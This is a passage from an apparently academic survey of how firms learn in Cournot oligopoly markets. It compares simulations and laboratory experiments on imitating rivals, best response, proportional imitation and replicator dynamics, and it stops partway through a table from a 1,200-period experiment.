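These results are averages over all the firms and all 25 runs, so they show where the market price went but not whether each firm produced the Nash quantity. Protopapas, Battaglia and Kosmatopoulos (2010), in *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games*, examined each firm's output. They ran Vriend's algorithm with separate pools and an interval of 50 in markets of four and of 20 firms, with three demand curves, and repeated each setting 300 times. Average output was statistically indistinguishable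 from the Nash quantity, but the output of individual firms was not. In one run where the Nash quantity was 86.9, the four firms produced on average 91.8, 65.4, 93.9 and 94.0. The firms never all produced the Nash quantity in the same period in any of these runs.

A likely reason is that firms gain little by correcting such errors. Given what its three rivals produced on average, the firm producing 65.4 would have done best with about 75.7, but that would have raised its profit by only about 2%. When the chance of selection is proportional to profit, a rule that earns 2% more gets only 2% more copies, and crossover and mutation can easily undo this advantage. Vriend's finding for separate pools therefore holds for the market as a whole, but individual firms need not be making best responses.

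### Shared pools that reach the Nash outcome

Protopapas and colleagues then let the firms learn from each other. At each revision, the program pooled all the firms' rules, applied selection, crossover and mutation to the pool, and returned the new rules to the firms. Each of the four firms now produced an average of 87.0, almost exactly the Nash quantity, although Vriend's result suggested that the market would move towards the competitive outcome. With a suitable mutation rate and pool size, all firms produced exactly the Nash quantity in as many as 89% of the periods.

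Floortje Alkemade, Han La Poutré and Hans Amman had found something similar in *On social learning and robust evolutionary algorithm design in the cournot oligopoly* (2007), which compared two ways of building a shared pool. One pool has as many rules as there are firms, while the other has more, and the firms take turns trying them. According to Protopapas and colleagues, the larger pool led four firms to the Nash price and total output, but only if it contained at least 20 rules. Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman later reported in *Robust Evolutionary Algorithm Design for Socio-Economic Simulation* (2008) that their earlier program had carried out mutation incorrectly. But when Protopapas and colleagues ran the larger-pool algorithm themselves, it again reached the Nash outcome.

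The size of the pool determines how many competing rules' scores a firm's output can lower. When four firms share four rules, all the rules are used in the same market at the same price. A rule that leads a firm to flood the market therefore lowers the score of every rule competing with it for a place in the next pool. When four firms share 100 rules and use four at a time, the same rule lowers the scores of only the three rules used alongside it. The other 96 are scored on profits from other periods, at prices it did not affect.

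A short calculation for the four-firm market shows how quickly the spite effect fades. Suppose that a pool of K rules contains one new rule with quantity x, that all the others have quantity q, and that the program draws four rules at random for each period. The new rule earns (99 − x − 3q) × x. Each of the other rules meets it in a fraction 3/(K − 1) of the periods in which it is used, and otherwise earns (99 − 4q) × q. The quantity q that no single new rule can beat on average is then

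q = 99 / (5 − 3/(K − 1)).

| Rules in the shared pool | Quantity that no single new rule can beat |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24.75 |
| 8 | 21.66 |
| 20 | 20.45 |
| 100 | 19.92 |

The formula gives the competitive quantity for a pool of four rules and approaches the Nash quantity of 19.8 as the pool grows. Most of the change occurs by 20 rules, which fits the minimum Alkemade and colleagues found. Protopapas and colleagues gave each of their four firms at least 20 rules, so the combined pools held at least 80.

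Whether firms learn from each other or alone therefore does not determine whether they drive their profits to zero. They overproduce when they compare quantities at a single price, either the price at which all of them sold in the same period or last period's price applied to quantities they did not produce. They move towards the Nash outcome when they judge each quantity by the profit it earned at the price it helped to set.

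Protopapas and colleagues consider the pooled version a better way to learn because every firm benefits from what the others have tried. Their firms have identical costs, though, so a quantity that suits one suits them all. With slightly different costs, the firms' output moved into the range between the Nash quantities for the lowest and highest cost, but the firms seldom reached the exact Nash outcome.

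The pooled firms also stopped at the Nash outcome, whereas Bergin and Bernhardt's firms, with their long shared record, went on to the collusive one. In the simulations by Protopapas and colleagues, each revision uses only the current pool's scores. A rule that does well against its current rivals spreads, and by the time its spread has lowered everyone's profits, the program has discarded the earlier, higher scores.

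## Laboratory markets in which people could or could not see their rivals' profits

Economists cannot assign people a learning rule the way programmers can assign one to simulated firms. They instead vary what participants see, because imitation requires knowing rivals' profits and best response requires knowing demand and costs. If two markets differ only in whether people see their rivals' profits, a difference in output measures the effect of that information, whatever rule people follow. Three teams, in Berlin, Amsterdam and Barcelona, independently ran experiments of this kind around 1997, and they disagree about how much people imitate.

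### Five versions of the four-firm market

Huck and colleagues ran the four-firm market of the earlier sections with 120 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each of the five versions had six groups of four, and each group stayed together for 40 periods. In every period after the first, each person had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change their quantity. Everyone received their profits plus a fixed 150 points per period, so people still earned something if their group's profits fell to zero.

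In two versions, people knew the demand and cost conditions and had an on-screen calculator that worked out the most profitable quantity to produce for any total output by their rivals. After each period they saw their rivals' total output, and in one of the two versions they also saw each rival's quantity and profit. In two other versions, people knew nothing about the market. In one they saw only their own profits, and in the other they also saw each rival's quantity and profit. People in the latter version lost money in almost every period. The team suspected that they did not understand the situation, so it added a fifth version in which it explained in outline that conditions were constant and the same for everyone, and that the price fell as total output rose.

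The table gives the average total output of a group. The benchmarks are 49.5 for the collusive outcome, 79.2 for the Nash outcome and 99 for the competitive outcome.

| Knowledge of the market | Rivals' quantities and profits | Periods 6–40 | Periods 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with calculator | Hidden | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Full, with calculator | Shown | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| Outline only | Shown | 105.1 | 96.4 |
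| None | Hidden | 102.1 | 93.6 |
| None | Shown | 146.7 | 138.9 |

The outline version leaves out one group, in which one person flooded the market in 18 of the last 20 periods and two others responded by producing nothing.

Showing people their rivals' results raised output whether or not they knew the market, and both increases are statistically significant. Among people with full knowledge, total output rose from 82.6 to 91.6, enough to cut a firm's profit per period from about 339 to about 170. Knowledge of the market lowered output towards the Nash level.

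No group managed to collude. Average output was above the Nash level in every group, and the price exceeded the collusive price in only 12 of 1,200 market periods. Now and then someone cut output to about 12 units but gave up after the others took advantage.

The people who saw only their own profits were strictly individual learners. Two of their six groups converged almost perfectly on the Nash outcome, but average output across all six stayed well above it. Output was still falling, so 40 periods may have been too few to search a range of about 10,000 possible quantities. Huck and colleagues also simulated a simple form of individual learning, in which a firm keeps changing its quantity in the same direction while its profit rises and reverses direction when its profit falls. The simulated firms ended up near the collusive outcome, at about 14 units each, because when they all happened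 to cut output together, they all earned more and kept cutting. About 79% of the decisions in this version of the experiment were compatible with that rule, but this count includes decisions to leave quantity unchanged, and a single group member who follows a different rule can lead the market elsewhere.

The losses in the version where people knew nothing about the market but could see their rivals are also hard to explain with the theory of imitation. Imitators who are losing money should copy whoever produces least, yet these groups still produced an average of 138.9 in the second half, far above the competitive level of 99.

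### The direction in which people moved

To explain these totals, Huck and colleagues estimated the pull of three quantities on people who could change their own: the best response to the last period, the top earner's quantity and the average of the rivals' quantities. A pull of 1 means people moved all the way to that quantity, and a pull of 0 means it had no influence.

| Knowledge of the market | Rivals' results | Best response | Top earner | Rivals' average |
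|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Hidden | 0.43 | – | 0.34 |
| Full | Shown | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Outline | Shown | – | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| None | Shown | – | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Where people could calculate a best response, it attracted them more than the top earner did. Of the 24 people who had full knowledge of the market and could see their rivals, 16 moved significantly towards the best response and six towards the top earner. Huck and colleagues suggest that this minority of imitators may account for the higher output. Where people could not calculate a best response, the top earner attracted them most. Eighteen of the 24 people who knew nothing about the market moved significantly towards the top earner, as did nine of the 20 who had the outline.

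Some of these pulls would appear even if nobody learned anything. In this market, 0.4 times the best response plus 0.6 times the rivals' average equals 19.8, whatever the rivals produce, as long as they leave room for a profit. A person who ignored everyone and chose at random around 19.8 would therefore show a pull of 0.4 towards the best response and 0.6 towards the average. The measured values of 0.43 and 0.34 are not very different. The same person would show no pull towards the top earner, so the figures in that column are better evidence of learning. Another sign that people did calculate best responses is that they opened the calculator in more than half of the periods in which they could change their quantity, though somewhat less often when they could also see their rivals' results.

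### Following the firm that sets the best example

Imitation need not lead to competition if people copy a firm other than the most successful one. *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, 1997) compared copying the most successful firm with copying the "exemplary" firm, the one whose quantity would give the highest profits if every firm chose it. Suppose the firms in the four-firm market produce 12, 20, 20 and 25. The firm producing 25 is the most successful, with a profit of 550. The firm producing 12 is the exemplary one, although it earns the least, 264. If all four firms produced 12, each would earn 612, but if all four produced 25, each would lose 25.

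In theory, following the exemplary firm leads to the collusive outcome instead of the competitive one. Under a third rule, each firm forms a belief about what its rivals will do and responds optimally to it, which leads to the Nash outcome. Offerman and colleagues designed three versions of a three-firm market, each meant to favour one of these rules. According to *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (Bigoni, 2008), the market lasted 100 periods, and everyone knew the demand and cost conditions. One version showed people only total output, which suits belief learning. Another added each rival's quantity, which allows people to spot an exemplary firm, and the last showed each rival's profit as well.

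The results largely matched the predictions. According to Bigoni, the competitive outcome was common only when groups saw their rivals' profits. The Nash outcome was the only resting point when they saw only the total quantity. The collusive outcome was a resting point in both versions that showed individual quantities, one of which also showed profits.

The effect on average output looks smaller. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, report that in an early draft of the Amsterdam study, output was higher when people saw rivals' quantities and profits than when they saw only the total, but not significantly, and was always at or below the Nash level. Both descriptions can be right if the extra information moved some groups towards competition and others towards collusion, and these effects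 partly cancelled out. The information that lets a person copy the top earner also lets people in a group of three notice that one of them is producing less and do the same. Groups of three may manage this more easily than the groups of four in Berlin, none of which managed to collude.

### A harder task without more imitation

People might copy others mainly when they cannot work out for themselves what to do. To test this, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend made the same market progressively harder to understand. Their 126 players in Barcelona played 22 periods in groups of two or three and could choose any whole-number quantity from 8 to 32. In the easy version, they had a table of profits for every combination of quantities and as much time as they wanted. In the hard version, they had one minute per decision and long lists of prices and costs instead of the table. The hardest version also left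 out the list of prices. In both harder versions, players saw everyone's profit, and a row of asterisks marked the top earner's quantity.

The table shows average output per firm in the last two periods, when profits were worth ten times as much money as before.

| Firms | Easy | Hard | Hardest | Nash | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 18.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Three | 23.7 | 24.3 | 26.4 | 22 | 30 |

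In the two-firm markets, output was significantly higher in both harder versions than in the easy one, but in the three-firm markets the differences were not significant. Output was below the competitive level everywhere and did not move towards it over time, even when players in the harder versions continued for another 12 periods. Huck and colleagues nevertheless interpret these figures as showing that markets become more competitive as the display puts more emphasis on rivals' profits. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend attribute the higher output in the harder versions to confusion. In the easy two-firm markets, many pairs colluded and the most common choice was 15, but in the harder versions collusion largely vanished and choices spread across the whole range.

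The data on individual decisions support the second reading, though they do not show that people ignored the top earner. In two-firm markets, imitate-the-best predicted people's exact choices much better in the easy version than in the hard one. Much of its accuracy in the easy version probably came from stable pairs. Two players who each keep producing 15 fit imitation, but they also fit a rule of never changing one's choice, and that rule predicted choices slightly better. In three-firm markets, imitation did not become significantly more accurate as the task got harder.

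Bosch-Domènech and Vriend also estimated how well the top earner's quantity and the best response predicted whether a player would raise or lower output. The top earner's quantity was the better predictor in every version. Its influence was the same in all versions, while the influence of the best response shrank by more than two thirds once the task became harder. Players in the harder markets therefore imitated about as much as those in the easier ones but calculated less.

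The gap between Barcelona and Berlin may come partly from the range of quantities firms could choose. People who know nothing about a market tend to start near the middle of the range. In Berlin the middle was 50 units per firm, about twice the competitive quantity, so everyone began with losses and had a reason to cut output. The losses stop once output falls to the competitive quantity, which makes it a natural place to pause. In Barcelona the middle was 20, the Nash quantity for two firms, and anyone who drifted upwards could remember earning more. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend simulated imitators who sometimes experiment, using 3,600 combinations of settings. Average output was always higher with the wider range, and convergence on the competitive outcome was more common with more firms.

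This explanation weakens the evidence from the Berlin groups that had only an outline of the market, the groups whose output came closest to 99. It does not explain the difference between the two versions with full market knowledge, because people in those versions did not start unusually high and had the same range and calculator whether or not they saw their rivals' results.

### Paying people to finish first

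In the session described earlier, only the higher earner in each pair was paid, and everyone ended at the competitive quantity of 30. That session used Barcelona's easy two-firm market. Under ordinary payment, with the same table and no time limit, nobody chose more than 22 in the last two periods.

Bosch-Domènech and Vriend ran this session to check that players could find the competitive quantity if they wanted to. They could, so the lower output under ordinary payment was not because players couldn't work out how to beat a rival. Most players in the easy version evidently cared more about earning a high profit than about earning more than their rivals.

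The result makes the Berlin experiment harder to interpret, because people who saw their rivals' profits may simply have wanted to catch up. Huck and colleagues themselves describe the top earner's influence partly in terms of a wish not to be the market's "sucker".

### Recording what people look at

Bigoni gave all participants access to the same information and recorded what they chose to read. The experiment, which led to a 2013 article by Bigoni and Fort, involved 48 students in Bologna in groups of four. They played 40 periods and had 30 seconds for each decision. The screen showed everyone's last profit, but students had to press separate buttons to see each rival's quantity, the rivals' total output, their own history or a profit calculator, and they could open only one at a time. The collusive, Nash and competitive quantities were 10, 16 and 20 per firm. Average output per firm was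 17.8, the most common choice was 20, and total output in most groups kept fluctuating until the end.

People spent more time looking at the calculator than at anything else. Its share of viewing time fell from 37% in the first half to 32% in the second, while the share spent on rivals' individual quantities rose from 24% to 31%. People spent little time looking at their own past results, which individual learning depends on.

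Bigoni then compared the information people looked at with the decisions they made. In the table below, a decision fits a rule if the person changed their quantity by 0.5 to 1.5 times the change that the rule recommends.

| What the person viewed longest | Fits copying the top earner | Fits best response | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' quantities, mainly the top earner's | 37% | 19% | 147 |
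| Rivals' quantities, mainly the others' | 24% | 23% | 290 |
| Calculator, after checking the rivals' total | 18% | 38% | 664 |
| Nothing | 14% | 15% | 97 |
| All decisions, including other cases | 21% | 28% | 1,824 |

Best response fits more decisions overall, but when people had mainly studied the top earner, imitation fits almost twice as many decisions as best response. Neither rule fits a majority of decisions in any row, and some decisions fit both because the two rules can give similar quantities.

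The direction of causation is harder to establish in the Bologna experiment than in the Berlin one, because participants in Bologna chose what to look at. Someone who already intends to copy the top earner will open that rival's box first. In one of the three sessions, participants produced more, paid more attention to rivals and used the calculator less. This fits the theory, but a single session of four groups could differ from the others for many reasons.

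### Prices, unequal costs and real firms

All of these markets had identical firms that chose quantities. Huck and colleagues also tested markets in which four firms sold somewhat different products and chose prices. The Nash price was 39.25, and imitators who rarely make mistakes would settle at 31.8. Over the last 20 periods, the average price was 45.2 when people saw only the average of their rivals' prices and 41.3 when they also saw each rival's price and profit. With six groups in each version, the difference was not significant. The effect seems to go in the same direction as in the quantity markets, but the evidence is weaker. In the published version of the study, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) conclude that more information leads to more competition.

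Stephen Rassenti and colleagues ran an experiment in which five firms with different costs competed for 75 periods. Bigoni reports that total output was much the same whether people saw each rival's output or only the total. They never saw their rivals' costs, and Huck and colleagues note that the least efficient firm's marginal cost parameter was nine times that of the most efficient, so these firms had little reason to copy each other.

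Competition authorities have usually worried that information about rivals makes markets less competitive. The economist George Stigler argued that cartels break down because their members can secretly undercut each other, which suggests that publishing each firm's behaviour would help a cartel survive. Huck and colleagues cite the Danish competition authority, which published individual concrete producers' prices to make the market more transparent. Prices rose by 15–20%, and the authority stopped publishing them. Concrete producers deal with the same few rivals for years, whereas the Berlin groups were strangers who met for 40 periods. In a later experiment with 1,200 periods, early competition gave way to collusion.

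The Berlin comparison is still good evidence that seeing rivals' profits makes people compete harder over a few dozen periods, at least when four identical firms choose quantities. It doesn't show whether they do so because they think the top earner's quantity is a good choice or because they want to catch up. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter has to show people the profits of others who face the same decision but sell in a different market, so that they can copy someone they aren't competing against.

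## Copying a rival or copying someone in the same position elsewhere

Imitation leads to the competitive outcome when firms copy the top earner in their own market, but to the Nash outcome when they copy the top earner among firms in the same position in other markets. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler proved this for a three-firm market and tested it on students in Bonn. Their paper, *Imitation* (2005), appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007.

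The four-firm market from the earlier sections shows why. Suppose there are many copies of this market, each with a northern, a southern, an eastern and a western firm, and every firm produces the Nash quantity of 19.8. In one market, the northern firm raises its output to 24.75. As before, it earns 367.5 and each of its rivals earns 294.0, so a rival that looks only at its own market will copy it. But northern firms in the other markets still earn 392.0. If northern firms compare themselves only with one another, none of them copies the increase, and the firm that made it has a reason to return to 19.8.

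A firm can learn from the undisturbed markets what it would have earned if it had not changed its output. An individual learner gets the same information from its own earlier profits. The table shows both comparisons for one firm's change of output at each of the three benchmarks.

| Starting outcome | One firm moves to | Its profit | Its rivals' profit | Profit in undisturbed markets | Rivals copy it | Counterparts elsewhere copy it |
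|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 30.9 | 957.1 | 382.9 | 612.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | 24.75 | 367.5 | 294.0 | 392.0 | Yes | No |
| Competitive | 12.375 | 153.1 | 306.3 | 0 | No | Yes |

Firms that copy their counterparts therefore abandon the competitive outcome, but they abandon the collusive one too. To show that they end up at the Nash outcome, Apesteguia and colleagues follow a series of single mistakes. One firm happens to switch to its best response and earns more than its counterparts, who copy it. Then a firm in another position does the same. This series cannot go round in circles because the game has a potential, a single number that changes by exactly as much as the profit of any firm that changes its output alone. In the four-firm market it is

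potential = 99 × total output − sum of the squared outputs − sum of the products of every pair of outputs.

The potential is 3,369.1 at the collusive outcome and 3,675.4 at the competitive one, and it reaches its maximum of 3,920.4 at the Nash outcome. Mistakes made one at a time can lead from any state to the Nash outcome, but leaving it takes at least two simultaneous mistakes, so it is the only stochastically stable state.

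### An experiment with fixed roles and changing rivals

The experiment divided 162 students into populations of nine, with three students in each of three roles. Students kept their roles for 60 periods. Every period, the computer randomly split each population into three markets, each with one student per role. Students did not know whom they were facing, which made it hard to build cooperation with a particular rival or to retaliate against one.

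Students chose among five actions labelled a to e, which stood for quantities of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. The price was 120 minus total output, and production cost nothing. The collusive quantity was 20, the Nash quantity 30 and the competitive quantity 40. Students knew only that their payoff depended on their own choice and those of two others, and that the rule linking choices to payoffs never changed. All three roles had the same payoffs, but nobody told the students this.

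After each period, everyone saw their own payoff. In one version of the experiment, they also saw the actions and payoffs of their two rivals. In another, they saw the actions and payoffs of the two people with the same role in the other markets. In the third, they saw the actions and payoffs of all four people, plus the average payoff in the population. Each version had six populations.

When people see both rivals and counterparts, the prediction depends on how they score an action that earned different amounts in different markets. Quantities of 30 and 36 are stochastically stable if they use its average payoff, and 40 is also stable if they use its best payoff. The table gives average quantities per person from the study's 2003 version and profits from the 2005 version. The simulated players copied the best action they saw 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

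| Whose results people saw | Predicted quantity | Simulated imitators | People, all periods | People, periods 31–60 | People's profit, periods 31–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same role, other markets | 30 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 804.6 |
| Both | 30, 36 or 40 | 33.6 | 31.7 | 32.3 | 691.1 |
| Rivals | 40 | 37.7 | 33.0 | 33.6 | 604.6 |

The versions came out in the predicted order, and both differences between adjacent versions are statistically significant. In the first period, before anyone had seen results, profits did not differ significantly. By the second half, people who saw their rivals' results earned 25% less than people who saw their counterparts' results.

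The figure of 30.3 is very close to the Nash prediction, but on its own it is weak evidence for that prediction, because someone who picked among the five actions at random would produce 29.8 on average. Individual choices in this version also varied almost as much as random ones, with an average variance of 54.4 against 57.0. People who saw only their counterparts may therefore have stayed near 30 without learning much.

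The difference between the versions is better evidence, because random choice would not produce it. Over all 60 periods, people who saw their rivals produced 2.6 units more than people who saw their counterparts. Among the simulated imitators the difference was 7.4 units, even though they chose at random a fifth of the time. What people saw clearly affected how much they produced, but many of them were not imitating.

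### People copied rivals more than counterparts

The individual choices confirm that imitation was common but far from universal. Counting cases in which people kept their previous action, 58% of choices fitted imitate-the-best, compared with 35% of simulated random choices. About 10% of the students made choices that fitted it more than 80% of the time. When people chose an action they had just seen, they usually copied or kept the best one. But in the version with counterparts, 41.5% of choices were actions they had not seen in the previous period.

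People were also more likely to copy the best action when the gap between its payoff and their own was larger. Among those who changed their action, an extra 100 points in this gap raised the probability of switching to the best action by about 5.5 percentage points when they saw rivals and by 2.5 percentage points when they saw counterparts.

This stronger response to rivals surprised Apesteguia and colleagues. As far as the students knew, a rival with a different role might have had different payoffs, so it made more sense to copy a counterpart. But in the questionnaire afterwards, 30 of the 54 students who saw both said that their rivals' payoffs had influenced them, and only 19 mentioned their counterparts'. The researchers suggest that copying is especially appealing when the person doing better is a competitor.

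That would support the idea that people in the Berlin markets were partly trying to catch up with their rivals. A simpler explanation is that large quantities consistently earn the most within one market, while the top earner across markets may only have been lucky enough to meet two people who produced little. The best action across markets then changes from period to period, and people have less reason to trust it. People did copy their counterparts in other markets to some extent, so a wish to beat rivals cannot explain all imitation.

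### Copying in proportion to the difference

Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that whom people imitate matters more than how they imitate. Their proofs cover every rule under which people never switch to an action that scored worse than their own and sometimes switch to the best one. These rules include imitate-the-best and more cautious rules based on Karl Schlag's work.

Schlag (1996) looked for a good rule for copying others when payoffs depend partly on luck, in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a working paper that became a 1998 article. In the model, each person sees one other person's latest action and payoff, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag required that a copying rule never lower people's expected payoff, whatever the odds of the payoffs from each action.

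Copying anyone who did better fails this test because it can move a population towards an action that pays less on average. For example, suppose a safe action always pays 30, and a risky one pays 100 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 40. When a person using the safe action meets one using the risky action, the safe player switches if the risky action has just paid 100, which happens 40% of the time. The risky player switches if it has paid 0, which happens 60% of the time. The population therefore drifts towards the safe action.

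Schlag's solution is proportional imitation. A person never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with

probability = (their payoff − own payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

In the example, the person using the safe action now switches with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, and the person using the risky action with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. This 10-percentage-point difference favours the better action and matches the difference in average payoffs, 10 out of 100. Schlag proves that a copying rule passes the test only if the difference in switching is proportional to the difference in payoffs. Among the rules that pass and raise expected payoffs fastest, proportional imitation is the only one under which people never copy someone who did worse.

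The guarantee holds when the two people face the same odds separately. It does not cover rivals in one market, because each one's choice changes what the other earns. In the four-firm market, where profits can range from -100 to 2,450, a rival using proportional imitation and earning 294.0 would copy the firm earning 367.5 with a probability of about 3%. The market therefore still moves toward the competitive outcome, but more slowly.

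The claim that whom people copy matters more than how they copy does not always hold. Under another of Schlag's rules, people sometimes copy actions that earned less than their own, and every uniform state is then stochastically stable, no matter whom they observe. Memory also matters, since Bergin and Bernhardt's firms observed their own rivals and still reached the collusive outcome by averaging profits over many periods. The claim is safest when people judge actions only by the latest period and never copy one that earned less than their own.

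### A population of copiers can learn like one individual

In a large population, proportional imitation closely follows the replicator dynamics, a standard equation from evolutionary biology for how the shares of competing types change. An action's share of the population changes by

share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff).

If the payoffs in the example are divided by 100, the risky action has an average payoff of 0.40 and the safe one 0.30. When half the population uses each, the population's average payoff is 0.35, and the risky action's share rises by 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.35) = 0.025 in one round. Counting the switches gives the same answer. A quarter of the population uses the safe action and meets someone using the risky one, and a fraction 0.28 of them switch. Another quarter does the reverse, and a fraction 0.18 of them switch, so the risky action's share rises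 by 0.25 × (0.28 − 0.18) = 0.025. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a short proof that the equation also holds when people compare single payoffs and copy only those who did better.

A person learning alone can follow the same path. In Cross learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning named after the economist John Cross, the learner chooses each action with some probability. After receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, the learner raises the chosen action's probability from π to π + r(1 − π) and multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − r. If the two actions start out equally likely, choosing the risky one raises its probability by 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 on average, and choosing the safe one lowers the risky one's probability by 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average. Each happens half the time, so the expected change in the risky action's probability is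 again 0.025.

Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the general calculation. An action with probability π and average reward R gains π × R(1 − π) from the times the learner chooses it. It loses π times the reward from each of the other actions, weighted by how often the learner chooses them. Together these give

expected change = π × (R − the learner's average reward),

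which is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of shares.

A single learner's probabilities fluctuate because each update depends on one reward. The learner can reduce the fluctuations by multiplying every update by a small step size, as in the version of the rule in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that, under certain conditions, such learning follows the replicator dynamics in continuous time. When those conditions don't hold, a second effect, which they call probability matching, also influences the learning.

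The result extends to games with several roles. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) shows that when separate populations play each other but copy only within their own population, each population changes on average like one reinforcement learner. Each agent picks a random member of its population and adopts that member's action with a probability equal to the action's payoff. If all the northern firms in a very large number of markets copied one another this way, the share producing each quantity would change in the same way as a single northern Cross learner's probabilities of choosing each quantity change on average.

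Copying alone does not produce the competitive outcome. Northern firms can learn only by copying each other and still behave like firms that learn only from their own results, as long as they do not copy the other firms in their market.

The match holds only for averages and for large populations. In a small population, an action can die out by chance, and copying cannot bring it back. Soma and colleagues simulated bees that choose among ten nest sites by a related copying rule. Swarms of 500 scouts usually found the best site, while swarms with too few scouts often settled on a worse one. The replicator dynamics also do not always settle at a Nash outcome. Bloembergen and colleagues show that in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the players' probabilities circle the Nash outcome forever.

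### When firms must keep up with the average

Comparing firms across markets can even lead to collusion. In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, Dixon (2000) modelled an economy with very many identical two-firm markets. Investors expect every firm to earn at least the economy's average profit. A firm that meets this standard keeps producing the same quantity, while one that falls short tries another, with every quantity having some chance of being tried. Dixon proved that the share of markets at the collusive outcome then approaches 100%.

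Two firms that collude earn the highest profit that a pair can share equally, so they never fall below the average and never change their behavior. In every other market, at least one firm must eventually earn less than the average, because the average rises as more pairs collude. Such firms keep experimenting until they happen to reach the collusive outcome too.

In Dixon's simulation, the price was 1 minus total output, and firms had no production costs. Each firm earned 0.125 at the collusive outcome and 0.111 at the Nash outcome. For about the first 50 rounds, more markets were at the Nash outcome than at the collusive one. But once average profit rose above 0.111, every firm in the Nash markets was earning less than the average and began to experiment. Average profit dropped repeatedly when whole groups of markets experimented at once, but it eventually converged to 0.125.

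A colluding firm could earn more for a while by raising its output from 0.25 to its best response of 0.375. Its profit would rise to 0.141 and its rival's would fall to 0.094. The rival would then start experimenting and might choose a quantity that hurt both firms. Dixon describes this as a kind of punishment, although the rival is only looking for an acceptable profit.

The theorem needs several conditions:

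- The two firms can reach the highest possible joint profit while earning equal amounts.
- In the long run, firms aim for at least the average profit, but never for more than the collusive profit.
- Firms that fall short have some minimum chance of trying every quantity.
- At least a small share of markets collude at some point.

If firms instead aimed for the highest profit that any firm had ever made, the result would not hold, because even colluding firms would be dissatisfied. It could also fail if firms had unequal costs, because the less efficient firm in a colluding pair would earn less than the average and start experimenting, unless investors expected less of it. Dixon considers the assumption that markets are identical more important than the assumption that there are very many of them, and leaves markets with more than two firms to later work.

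Dixon's firms and the role imitators both look beyond their own market, but they reach different outcomes because they respond differently to what they see. Role imitators copy any counterpart that earns more, including one that has just broken away from collusion to earn 957.1 instead of 612.6. Dixon's firms are content with the average, so another firm's temporary gain does not tempt them. This further limits the claim that whom agents imitate matters more than how they imitate.

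Collusion also emerges in later models when success across markets determines which decision rules spread. Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002), in *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, simulated two-firm markets with 1,176 rules for responding to the rival's last quantity. A rule close to repeating that quantity earned only 0.041 on average against the full set, while the most profitable rule, which was close to best response, earned 0.075. But as unprofitable rules died out, the population usually moved to or near the collusive outcome. With more random mutation, a wider variety of rules survived and the population moved back towards best response.

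Ding and colleagues describe a model by Juang and Sabourian (2021) in which people compare the payoffs of the rules used by those in the same role in separate groups. If enough rules are available and the likelihood of mistakes depends on payoffs in a particular way, firms in a Cournot market end up colluding. The result does not apply if the only rules available are imitate-the-best and best response.

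### Whose results a shared log contains

These comparisons also matter when several agents learn from a shared log of their actions and results. Suppose the agents compete in four-firm markets at the Nash outcome, where each chooses 19.8, and one of them tries 24.75. A log of that market alone would show the highest profit for 24.75, while a log of agents in the same position across all the markets would show it for 19.8.

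If the log contains every agent in every market, and agents average the profits recorded for each quantity, whether they switch to the larger quantity depends on the number of markets. With three markets, the average profit is 367.5 for 24.75 and 365.3 for 19.8, so they would switch. With four markets, the average for 19.8 rises to 372.4, so they would not. With a smaller increase, from 19.8 to 20, an agent would appear to have done better than the rest in a log of up to 74 markets, even though its own profit had fallen slightly.

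Agents therefore can't rely on more data to remove the error unless they can tell which entries came from the same market. Anyone using a shared log needs to know whether it records an agent's rivals or agents doing the same job in separate settings.

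## What happens when learners can give up imitation

People who start out copying the top earner can learn to stop, and in small groups they may then collude. Most of the laboratory markets described so far lasted 40 to 60 periods, which is long enough for imitation to drive profits down but perhaps too short for people to learn how to raise them again. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2013, published in a journal in 2015), Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets of two and three firms for 1,200 periods.

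### 1,200 periods of four seconds

The participants were 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each period lasted only four seconds, so that 1,200 periods would fit into two hours. A graph on the screen showed what every firm in the market had produced and earned in the last period. Students clicked on the graph to change their quantity, which otherwise stayed the same. They knew that payoffs worked the same way for everyone, never changed, and depended only on the quantities chosen in their own market, but they did not know how payoffs depended on those quantities. After every 400 periods, they moved to a new market with people they had not faced before.

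In these markets buyers spent 120 in total whatever the price, so the price was 120 divided by total output. Each unit cost 10 to make, and every firm also received 10 points per period. Because the firms' joint revenue was fixed, they earned the most together by producing as little as possible. The collusive quantity was therefore the lowest that students could choose, and the competitive quantity was the highest. If one of two colluding firms cheated by switching to its best response, its profit rose from 69 to 109. With three firms, it rose from 49 to 101.

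The table gives the median quantity and profit per firm.

| | Quantity, two firms | Profit, two firms | Quantity, three firms | Profit, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
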